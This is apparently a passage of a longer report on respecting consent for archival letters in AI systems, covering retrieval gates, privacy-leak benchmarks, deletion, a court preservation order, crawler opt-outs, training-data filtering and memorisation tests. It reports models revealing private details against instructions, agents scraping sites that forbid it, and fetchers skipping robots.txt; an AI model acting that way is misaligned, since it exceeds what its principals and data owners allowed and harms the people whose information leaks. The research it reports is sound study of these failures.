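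Suppose instead that the society puts letter B in the input with the instruction "You may quote letter B but not paraphrase it." The model then uses both the letter and the instruction to calculate every word of its answer. The instruction may make a paraphrase unlikely, but it can't remove B from the calculation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates once it has the text.

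Filtering before the search also keeps a withheld letter from affecting the answer. If the software instead takes the five best matches and then drops three because they come from letter B, the model receives only two passages. A message such as "3 results withheld", in reply to a question about an adoption, may also suggest to the visitor that somebody wrote about one. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of leak by checking permission before the software fetches or ranks any content.

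Thornton and colleagues place a small program, the gate, between the model and the documents. The gate reads a document's label, the requester's role and a list of which patients each requester is responsible for. It never reads the document itself or the wording of the request. In a simulated clinic with 24 users and 105 documents, they tested all 2,520 pairs of user and document, and the gate followed the written policy every time. This is expected of a fixed rule, and they present the result as a check that the program works.

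The guarantee depends on the labels being correct, though. When language models wrote the labels, they chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents, but the worst model reproduced the list of who may see a document for only 23 per cent. Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings. So the society should copy the teacher's answers from her form rather than ask a model to infer what she would have wanted.

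Using a language model as the filter also gives up the guarantee. In *ARBITER* (2025), a model that checked outputs for access violations reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites an experiment in which having the database engine itself check access cut leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. That result alone proves little, since a system with a 0.2 per cent leak rate would get through 1,000 queries without a leak about one time in seven. The better reason to trust the database check is that the engine never returns a forbidden row.

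All these systems were built to control who may see a document, while the teacher's tiers also control what the software may do with it. Thornton and colleagues' gate returns either "permit" or "deny". For letter B, the society's gate would need a third result, "show to the visitor but not to the model", which would require a small change to the program.

### How well models keep to limits on what they know

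Filtering can't enforce every permission. The teacher might allow summaries of letter C for visitors interested in the flood but not want the assistant to bring up her sister's illness, which C also mentions. The model then has C in its input, and the society depends on the model's judgement to leave the illness out.

Researchers have tested this kind of judgement mostly using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where someone first disclosed it. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to a landlord. *PrivacyLens* (2024), an early benchmark, tested models carrying out actions for a user and found that neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem of inappropriate sharing.

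In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested models that keep memories of a user between conversations. They invented ten people, each with about 147 personal details, and gave the models these details together with a task, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. For each task, GPT-5 labelled details as necessary or inappropriate to share. It did this while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and only unanimous labels counted.

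The main measure is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, over all the tasks and five attempts at each. It ranged from 14.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 69.1 per cent for Qwen-3 32B. But GPT-4o also left out more than half of the details that the tasks required. For GPT-5, the figure was 0.1 per cent after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent with five attempts at each task.

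Such growth is what one would expect from a small risk that comes up again and again. If a model reveals a detail with probability *p* in each answer, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent over five answers and 87 per cent over 200. An archive with a few visitors a day would reach 200 answers within months.

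The models in that study are now old, and its data has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the released version and some memories make sense only next to others. But three benchmarks from 2026 show similar problems in other settings. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had models write workplace messages using documents they had retrieved, some of which were unsuitable for the recipient. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a whole team's data and asked for a decision, such as how to discharge a hospital patient, that depended on only a few of the facts. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 936 office tasks across email, documents, calendars and other applications.

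| Benchmark | What counts as a violation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A detail revealed in at least one unsuitable task, over five attempts | GPT-4o, 14.8% | Qwen-3 32B, 69.1% |
| Fu and colleagues | A message with at least one sensitive item | DeepSeek-R1, 15.8% | Grok-3, 50.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues, one model with all the data | An unsuitable detail in the model's notes for the decision, in any of three runs | GPT-6 Astra, 19.3% | Kimi-K2.5, 49.5% |
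| Guo and colleagues | A task in which the agent leaked protected information, one run | Claude Opus 5, 32.5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.4% |

The rates can't be compared across rows, because each team counted something different. Guo and colleagues also wrote their tasks to provoke leaks. They never asked for protected information directly, but they might ask for a briefing that "stands alone", which can lead an agent to include too much. Gupta and colleagues counted details in the notes a model gathers before deciding, though those details may never reach a recipient. People also disagree about what is appropriate. Human annotators agreed with the appropriateness labels in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark 86.5 per cent of the time, so some of the violations are debatable.

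Even so, the newer models do not do well. Gupta and colleagues' figures in the table all come from runs with a strict instruction to put privacy first, yet Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model when they tested it in autumn 2026, had a rate of 40.3 per cent. Stricter instructions also tend to make a model withhold things it should share. Mireshghallah and colleagues found this with GPT-5, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports the same trade-off for models that answer database questions under access rules. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training on harmless material can make a model worse at judging what to keep private.

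Gupta and colleagues sorted the details by how relevant they looked. GPT-5.6 Sol passed along only 0.2 per cent of the details that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9 per cent of those that seemed relevant and shouldn't have counted. So an assistant told not to use letter B would probably comply when a visitor asks about the school play, but would be most likely to use it when the visitor asks about the flood, because letter B contains the best answer.

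Splitting up the data reduced violations more consistently than changing the model. Averaged over eight models, the violation rate fell from 36.8 per cent when one model held all the data to 19.0 per cent when each user had a separate agent holding only that user's data. However, the agents also missed more of the facts they needed. A separate program that screens the model's notes cut violations to about 6 per cent, but let through only 77.9 per cent of the necessary facts. Without such a program, GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation rate of 24.8 per cent and gathered 97.0 per cent of the facts.

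None of these benchmarks tests the teacher's rule that a model may quote letter B but not summarise it. They test whether a detail may go to a particular person or be used for a particular task, and the judges look for the detail in the output, so a quotation and a paraphrase count the same. Her rule is also more explicit than a social norm, so models may follow it better than these rates suggest. A test would be fairly easy to build, because a program can check whether each sentence about the flood appears word for word in letter B.

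Some commercial systems restrict quotation instead. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic's instructions for Claude's search tool told the model not to reproduce more than a short sentence of what it found, possibly because of copyright lawsuits. An assistant with such instructions would paraphrase B by default. The society can avoid this by having ordinary software, rather than a model, copy the passage from B onto the screen.

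### Which permissions a summary inherits

Suppose a volunteer now asks the assistant for a one-page summary of the teacher's letters about the flood, to save on the society's website. The summary may use letters C and D but not B, even though B is the most useful. The page can still link to B below the summary, because the teacher allows retrieval.

The saved page is a new item, and nobody has filled in a form for it. The safest rule is to allow a use of the summary only if every letter in it allows that use:

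uses of the summary = uses of C ∩ uses of D = {storage, retrieval, summarisation}

The society may keep the page, let visitors find it and have a model summarise it, but neither the society nor a contractor may train a model on it. As in Keller and Thomson's draft, a single refusal is enough to prohibit a use.

The rule can be too strict. If D also includes the fact that the flood reached the mill on Tuesday, a summary with only that fact takes nothing from C that isn't also in D. One refusal among 500 letters would also keep a summary of all 500 out of training. But this is a small problem for the society, because it can produce a second summary from only the letters with permission for training and use that one.

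In another respect, the rule isn't strict enough. Suppose letter C mentions that a neighbour's son spent the winter at Larch House, and letter D explains that Larch House was the county's tuberculosis hospital. A summary of both may state that the boy had tuberculosis, which neither letter does. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, measured this risk in assistants with long-term memory. They wrote 288 fictional histories in which several conversations reveal something sensitive about a person only when combined. They then gave the assistants an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and told them not to volunteer private facts.

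Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of the histories, depending on which of six memory systems it used. When it had the complete conversations in its input, the figure was 22.9 per cent. A larger model might reveal the secret less often, or it might be better at making the connection. No label on C or D alone would catch the problem, so somebody at the society should read a summary before publishing it.

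### Withdrawing letter C

A year later the teacher withdraws letter C altogether. The saved summary mixes C with D, and deleting only the sentences that seem to come from C isn't reliable, because C may also have affected how the model described D. It is simpler to delete the whole summary and generate a new one from D alone. The new summary inherits D's permissions, so the society could train on it.

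Keeping the page online after the withdrawal is a continuing use of the old summary, though the society might argue that it made the summary lawfully while it had permission. A good consent form would specify what happens to existing summaries if permission is withdrawn. If the form doesn't, the society should take the page down, since replacing it takes little work.

To remove C completely, the society has to reach:

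- the letter's file, any working copies and the backups
- its passages and embeddings in every index, including any keyword index
- search results and answers that the software has kept for reuse
- saved summaries and translations, and anything a model later wrote from them
- saved conversations and the assistant's memory, from which the software could feed C back to the model
- the society's own logs
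- copies and logs at outside companies that compute embeddings, run the model or host backups
- collections of letters set aside for testing or training
- copies that visitors have downloaded or emailed, where the society can only ask

Some of these take time, because backups may expire on a schedule and an outside company has its own procedures. The society can stop new uses sooner if the filter looks up C's permission in one central list whenever someone asks a question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that systems that store a label with every passage have to rewrite all the affected labels when a permission changes. If the software misses one, that part of C stays available.

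To find the summaries it has to delete, the society also needs a record of which letters went into each one. The retrieval logs can supply this, though they contain copies of their own. If the teacher withdraws only her permission for summarisation, C becomes like B. Its passages stay in the index, but the society has to delete the summary and stop sending C's passages to the model. Either way, visitors who have read the summary will still know what it said.

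### When a court forbids deletion

An operator that intends to delete data can also lose the right to do so. OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days of deletion, unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted its records of ChatGPT's outputs as evidence.

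In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May the judge ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025). OpenAI challenged the order and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

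According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also didn't affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their inputs and outputs.

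The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the judge approved in October. That agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to go on preserving logs for accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers had named. Later in October, OpenAI said that it was storing the data from April to September 2025 separately, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it would use it only to meet legal obligations.

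In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding tools that could search its data for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the lawsuit was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

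The order overrode only the promise about storage. OpenAI told users that their training settings still applied, so if a user had refused training, a deleted chat could stay in a legal archive without any model being trained on it. If an American history society had summarised letter C through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface in the summer of 2025, the logged summary could have stayed in that archive after the teacher withdrew the letter. A zero-retention agreement would have prevented this, because OpenAI would not have kept a log of the summary.

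## Keeping refused items out of training

The history society can keep letter C out of its own training runs by leaving the file out. But once C is on its website, honouring the teacher's refusal also depends on companies the society has never dealt with. A company building a training set from the web crawls pages itself or uses pages someone else has crawled. It then assembles a dataset, removes near-duplicates and mixes the result with other datasets. At any of these steps, it can lose track of the refusal and keep the letter.

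### Do crawlers obey?

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a test of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. The researchers set up two websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name, and logged visits for six months from September 2024. Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without fetching the file.

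That is fairly good news about the large companies' training crawlers, but the researchers identified crawlers by their declared names and known addresses, so they could not have counted one that posed as an ordinary browser.

Assistants that open pages on a user's behalf have a worse record. Of 23 crawlers behind third-party apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never fetched robots.txt. When the same researchers asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the forbidden pages in November 2024, both fetched the file and stopped.

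By autumn 2026, ChatGPT's fetcher had stopped checking robots.txt. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked several companies' models about pages on servers the researchers controlled, and logged every request. For 99.9 per cent of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. They saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a refusal, but a fetcher that never reads the file can hardly follow it. xAI's requests also carried browser names, so a site owner can't block them by name, and they came from more than a thousand networks.

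OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. According to PPC Land, Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

Opening a page to answer a question is summarisation, which the teacher allows for C. But if a visitor who has agreed to training on their chats asks a chatbot about C, the company might train on the conversation, including the letter's text, and nothing in the chat would record the teacher's refusal.

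AI agents can also collect the data. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested agents on 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Explicit instructions raised Claude's compliance to 40.1 per cent, and links to the site's terms and robots.txt raised it to 41.5 per cent. When the prompt told agents to ignore the rules, GPT complied on 11.7 per cent of the sites and Grok on 0.6 per cent. A company that wants its agents to respect refusals would do better to block the forbidden addresses in ordinary software.

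### A dataset made of addresses

A crawler's compliance with a refusal doesn't protect items that someone else later downloads with different software. This happens routinely with image datasets. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs at the centre of the DataComp project. CommonPool's creators extracted image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, the public web archive. They published only the addresses and captions, so anyone training on CommonPool must download the images again.

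The download tool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default, and most refusals name particular crawlers. Lee and colleagues checked robots.txt files for the 50 domains that supply the most images in an English-language sample. Of the images whose host's file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, 93.1 per cent were on sites that blocked it entirely. Only 3.9 per cent of the images whose host's file had a rule for all crawlers were on sites that blocked all crawlers entirely. A researcher using the standard tool could therefore download many images whose hosts had blocked AI crawlers by name.

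The list also omits the page where each image appeared. A photograph on the society's website may be stored on a hosting company's servers, and the list gives only its address there. Someone who wanted to check the society's terms of use would not know which society to look up.

Lee and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the images from the top 50 domains came from services whose terms prohibit scraping. This is a rough guide to how many owners objected, because most of those terms don't mention AI, some belong to hosting companies rather than the sites that displayed the images, and the top 50 domains cover only about 45 per cent of the English sample. Lee and colleagues also estimated that about 122 million images carry a copyright notice or claim, but this is weaker evidence about consent, since a notice asserts ownership without specifying what the owner would allow.

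### Refusals that come after the crawl

Many CommonPool images come from sites that now block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. CCBot respects robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites' owners blocked it only after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Owners could hardly have acted much earlier, since OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, while web archives go back more than a decade.

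The IETF draft lets a company keep using copies it fetched before a refusal. The developers of Apertus, a pair of Swiss language models, chose a stricter rule. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they applied refusals from January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected between 2013 and 2024:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to two large web datasets, one English and one multilingual.
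2. They took the top million English domains and the top million others, and downloaded each site's current robots.txt where the site was still online.
3. They looked for rules against a list of AI crawlers.
4. They deleted everything those rules now blocked, whatever year it came from.

The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. The team applied it to all their datasets, which matters because the English ones all derive from Common Crawl and overlap. A page deleted from one could otherwise have come back through another when the team mixed them.

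The method would probably have missed letter C. A local history society publishes too little text to rank among the top million domains, and the team treated a site with no available robots.txt as having given permission. This rule also counted the owners of abandoned websites as consenting, though they may have died or stopped paying for the domain. The filter ignored refusals in a site's terms of use or a photograph's metadata. Where a domain had changed hands, it applied the current owner's robots.txt to the previous owner's writing.

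Still, this is much better than checking only at the time of the crawl, and it takes little compute compared with training. A developer could also repeat the check during training. Apertus 70B received its main training data in five stages, so the team could have dropped newly refused pages between stages, though a filter can't undo training on pages the model has already seen.

### Near-duplicates

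Developers remove near-duplicates because repeated text wastes computation. One common way to find them is to break each document into short overlapping word sequences and calculate what share of the sequences two documents have in common:

similarity = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

The society's page has the sentence "The flood reached the mill on Tuesday", and the niece's version adds "morning". The first version has five three-word sequences, and the second has the same five plus one more, so the similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. A tool with a threshold of 0.8 would treat them as the same text and keep one.

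The order of the steps determines what happens to letter C. If the company checks permissions first, it deletes the society's copy, and the niece's copy stays because it no longer has a duplicate. If the company removes duplicates first, the result depends on which copy the tool keeps. It is safer to compare every refused item with the whole dataset before deleting anything, and then delete all close copies.

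Hernández-Cano and colleagues have already used a similar method to keep test questions out of Apertus's fine-tuning data. They searched the data for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in a test, and deleted an example if the overlaps added up to more than half of the test question. They even found hundreds of translated test problems, because the formulas still matched.

Using the method for refusals raises two difficulties. To recognise copies, the company has to keep the refused text or fingerprints of it, but some owners will have refused storage as well. The company also has to decide whose refusal counts. If a news site that refuses training has reprinted a university's press release, removing every copy of the release would also remove the university's own page, though the university may want everyone to read it.

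### Copies and quotations

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much text from refusing sites remains in a dataset after a developer removes those sites. They applied the same kind of retrospective filter as Apertus to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, then counted the remaining documents that shared a 50-gram (a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces) with pages from three refusing sites.

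| Refusing site | Matching documents before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The filter lowered the rate of matches by 9 to 35 per cent. Not every remaining match is a leak. In the examples Fan and colleagues examined, many of the New York Times matches were republished articles, whereas Medical Xpress had itself taken the matching text from elsewhere. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites.

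Short quotations are harder to catch. Suppose the niece quotes 40 words of a 500-word letter in a 1,000-word blog post. The two texts share 38 of 1,458 three-word sequences, a similarity of less than 0.03. No duplicate filter would connect them, and a 50-gram search would miss the quotation because it is only 40 words long.

Copies can also defeat a safeguard during training. Apertus's developers used a method meant to stop the model from memorising passages word for word. In a test on 10,672 book passages, the model closely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear all over the web in slightly different versions.

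### Text written by other models

Suppose a company uses a model that has processed C to rewrite web pages as study questions. A question about when the flood reached the mill could draw on the letter without repeating any of its phrases. Such *synthetic text* is a new item with no robots.txt history, and comparing word sequences won't trace it back to C. A developer would need a record of both the model's input and its training data.

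The Apertus team checked the licences of its fine-tuning datasets and excluded sources that had refused AI training. The fine-tuning data includes about 157,000 synthetic examples from a collection called EuroBlocks. The licence on a synthetic dataset covers only the text, so checking it can't rule out that the model that wrote the text was trained on refused items.

Developers also train one model directly on another's answers, which is a form of *distillation*. Imagine a "teacher" model that has memorised letter C and, after the words "The flood reached the mill on", gives "Tuesday" a probability of 90 per cent. A developer can train a second model, the "student", to match the first one's probabilities. The loss for each word is then

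loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher model's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so training pushes the student towards 90 per cent for "Tuesday", though nobody ever gave it the letter. If the developer has only the teacher's written answers, the effect is similar, since about nine in ten of its completions will contain the word. The fact passes on only if the prompts bring it up, so a teacher that answers nothing but algebra problems is unlikely to mention the mill.

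For the last phase of Apertus's training, two Llama models and three Qwen models wrote candidate answers to about 453,000 prompts. The team had removed prompts from sources that forbid crawling, but it could not filter what the five models had learned from such sources, because the developers of such models don't release their training data. That also makes it hard to measure how much refused text enters a model through generated answers, though with this many examples there is ample opportunity for it to happen. A developer could prevent this by generating answers only with models whose training data is documented and respects the same refusals, but there are few such models.

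### What compliance costs

If leaving out refused items made models much worse, few companies would do it voluntarily. Fan and colleagues tested whether it does by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the sites that refused. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole news industry refusing.

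| Training data | Average of ten general tests | Questions on New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without refusing sites | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Without refusing sites or news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The two models' general scores are practically the same. The second model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine tests it averaged 0.3 points lower than the model trained on everything, and neither difference means much.

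Fan and colleagues found that leaving out refused sites consistently lowered scores only in medicine. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the refused medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent. Refused news sites gave no clear benefit, and refused maths and science sites made no difference on a science test.

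These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from the refused pages. Fan and colleagues also think that removing the news publishers did so little harm partly because other sites had republished their articles, so copies stayed in the training data. A developer who also removed the copies might lose more, though facts that others reported independently would remain.

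Training a model only on openly licensed text is a stricter test than respecting opt-outs. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Two models with 7 billion weights trained on it in 2025 performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were then about two years old.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the effect of applying licence rules to fine-tuning data alone. After they removed examples with unsuitable licences from a popular collection, the average over 13 test scores fell from 0.466 to 0.435. (Their text gives 0.443 and 0.417, but those are the scores on just one of the tests.) The biggest drop, from 0.513 to 0.253, was in the stricter of two scores for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Some other scores rose slightly. So a few million fine-tuning examples may be harder to replace than 8 per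 cent of the web.

The finished Apertus 70B averaged 51.4 per cent on six tests its developers had kept aside, compared with 65.8 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. This gap cannot be attributed to the opt-outs, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their fine-tuning.

### Do opt-outs skew the data?

A developer might object that the sites that refuse are not a random sample. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that by April 2024 robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered just over 5 per cent of the tokens in several large web datasets, but more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* also reports that popular misinformation sites are among those that explicitly welcome AI crawlers. On this view, honouring refusals means a model learns less from newspapers and medical publishers and more from people promoting an agenda.

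When Fan and colleagues sorted their pages by topic and format, they found that the filter had slightly reduced the share of news articles and of science and technology pages, and slightly increased the share of personal blogs. The rest of the distribution hardly changed.

Developers also make much larger changes to their data for their own reasons. For 20 widely used languages, Apertus's developers kept only the third of the web text that a quality classifier rated highest, and later only the top tenth. A team that discards that much can also rebalance what is left, for instance by using more of the medical text it has permission to use.

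A developer can also ask publishers for permission. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. The quality of the refused text is a good reason to pay for it, but hardly justifies using it without permission. However, a small medical journal may never get an offer, and a university team may have no money to make one. In such cases, the loss of medical knowledge is a real drawback of respecting refusals, and it will probably grow if more specialist publishers opt out.

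## What a trained model retains of its training items

Suppose a company has trained a model on text from the web. Letter D was in the training data with the teacher's permission, and the niece's copy of letter C got in because nobody connected it with the refusal. The company then deletes both files, but this doesn't undo the small changes the letters made to the model's weights. The effect on the teacher depends largely on whether anyone can get the text back out of the model.

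### Memorisation and extraction

The probability that a model gives to a whole passage after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 50 per cent, the passage has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. At 90 per cent per token the result is 0.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 60 per cent. A model therefore reproduces a long passage reliably only if it gives every token a probability close to 100 per cent.

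*Memorisation* occurs when a model's weights encode a particular training item, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. *Extraction* means getting the model to output a memorised item exactly or almost exactly. A model can memorise a passage that nobody could extract in practice. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a billion to a passage of letter C, but only one in 10²⁰ to passages from similar letters that it never trained on. Training on C has clearly raised the passage's probability, yet someone would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of seeing it.

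### The standard test

Researchers usually test for extraction with a 100-token passage from the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, match the original exactly.

A test that always takes the most probable token produces only one answer per prompt, whereas chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this test misses. When Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with the most probable tokens, the result differs slightly from the book, so the test does not count the passage as extracted. But when the model chooses at random among the 40 most likely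 tokens at each step, it produces the exact text about one time in seven.

The probabilistic form of the test avoids this by calculating the probability of the true continuation, which takes a single pass through the model. In that study, a passage counts as extractable if the probability is at least 0.001. The number of attempts *n* needed for a chance *q* of at least one success is

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

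If each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.001 of succeeding, about 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 2,995 give a 95 per cent chance. Few visitors would ask the same thing 693 times, but a short program could easily do it.

Exact matching also undercounts, because it misses near-copies that would still worry the teacher. The exact *Gatsby* passage and two slight variants have a combined probability of 36 per cent. Including near-matches raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

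### When a match is evidence

A model can also output a training item without having memorised it. If letter C ends with "I look forward to hearing from you", any competent model will complete the phrase after the first few words. The prompt may also already contain the text. When asked to repeat passages given in the prompt word for word, OLMo 2 32B Instruct did so for 70.1 per cent of passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of passages it had never trained on.

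That experiment comes from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, which proposes comparing every suspected case with *controls*. These are items of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on, for instance because they appeared after training ended. The researchers score the item and the controls in the same way, usually by the probability of the true continuation. With *N* controls, the item's *conformal p-value* is

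p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the item) / (N + 1)

They choose an acceptable false-positive rate α beforehand and claim memorisation only if the p-value is at most α. This means the item must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-highest control score. If letter C scores above it, at most nine controls score as high as C, and the p-value is at most 10/1,000. If C ties with the tenth control, the p-value is at least 11/1,000, which is too high to support a claim. The rule works because an untrained letter of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would rank in the top ten 1 per cent of the time.

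The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 50 controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so no score could pass a 1 per cent test. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate also applies to each letter separately, so a company that checks 10,000 letters it never trained on should expect about 100 false alarms. A letter that fails the test may still be in the weights, since a different prompt might have raised its score.

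Finding suitable controls may be harder than the arithmetic, because the teacher would need hundreds of similar letters that no model had trained on. Cooper and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, since there are no new Arthur Conan Doyle stories to compare with the old ones. Researchers can use other detective fiction instead, but then a high score might partly reflect how predictable Conan Doyle's style is.

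Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. They used the standard 50-token prompt and continuations of two lengths.

| Length of continuation | Exact matches on training passages | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

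1.84 is 24 per cent of 7.54, so predictable text would have produced roughly a quarter of the short matches even without memorisation, though the comparison can't identify which ones. The 50-token false-positive rate is based on a single control, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

The longer test also detects more memorisation, despite its lower match rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, Cooper and colleagues detected memorisation in 2.64 per cent of passages with 50-token continuations, compared with 1.06 per cent with 10-token ones. Models often assign probabilities near 100 per cent to short continuations they were not trained on, so a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 95 per cent to count as evidence of memorisation, while a 50-token one needed only about 1 in 100,000.

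Short matches have already produced inflated claims about books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book after further training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains why these figures are not valid evidence. (This is the A. Feder Cooper who led the studies above, not the Cooper who criticised the shared opt-out token.) The measure counts any run of five words that also occurs in the book, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the paper reports coverage of 20 to 51 per cent with no matching run longer than 20 words.

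Cooper has helped to develop competing measures, but the objection rests on Liu and colleagues' published procedure, which anyone can check. Liu and colleagues also found much longer matches, up to about 460 words, so the models had certainly memorised parts of some books, though the percentages don't show how much.

### How much of a book a model retains

To test a whole book, Cooper and colleagues run the 50-token test on overlapping passages, moving through the text in small steps. They calculate what share of the book lies in at least one passage that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, they take a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended, remove its quotations of older works, and use the highest score of any remaining passage. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which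 the model had very probably trained on.

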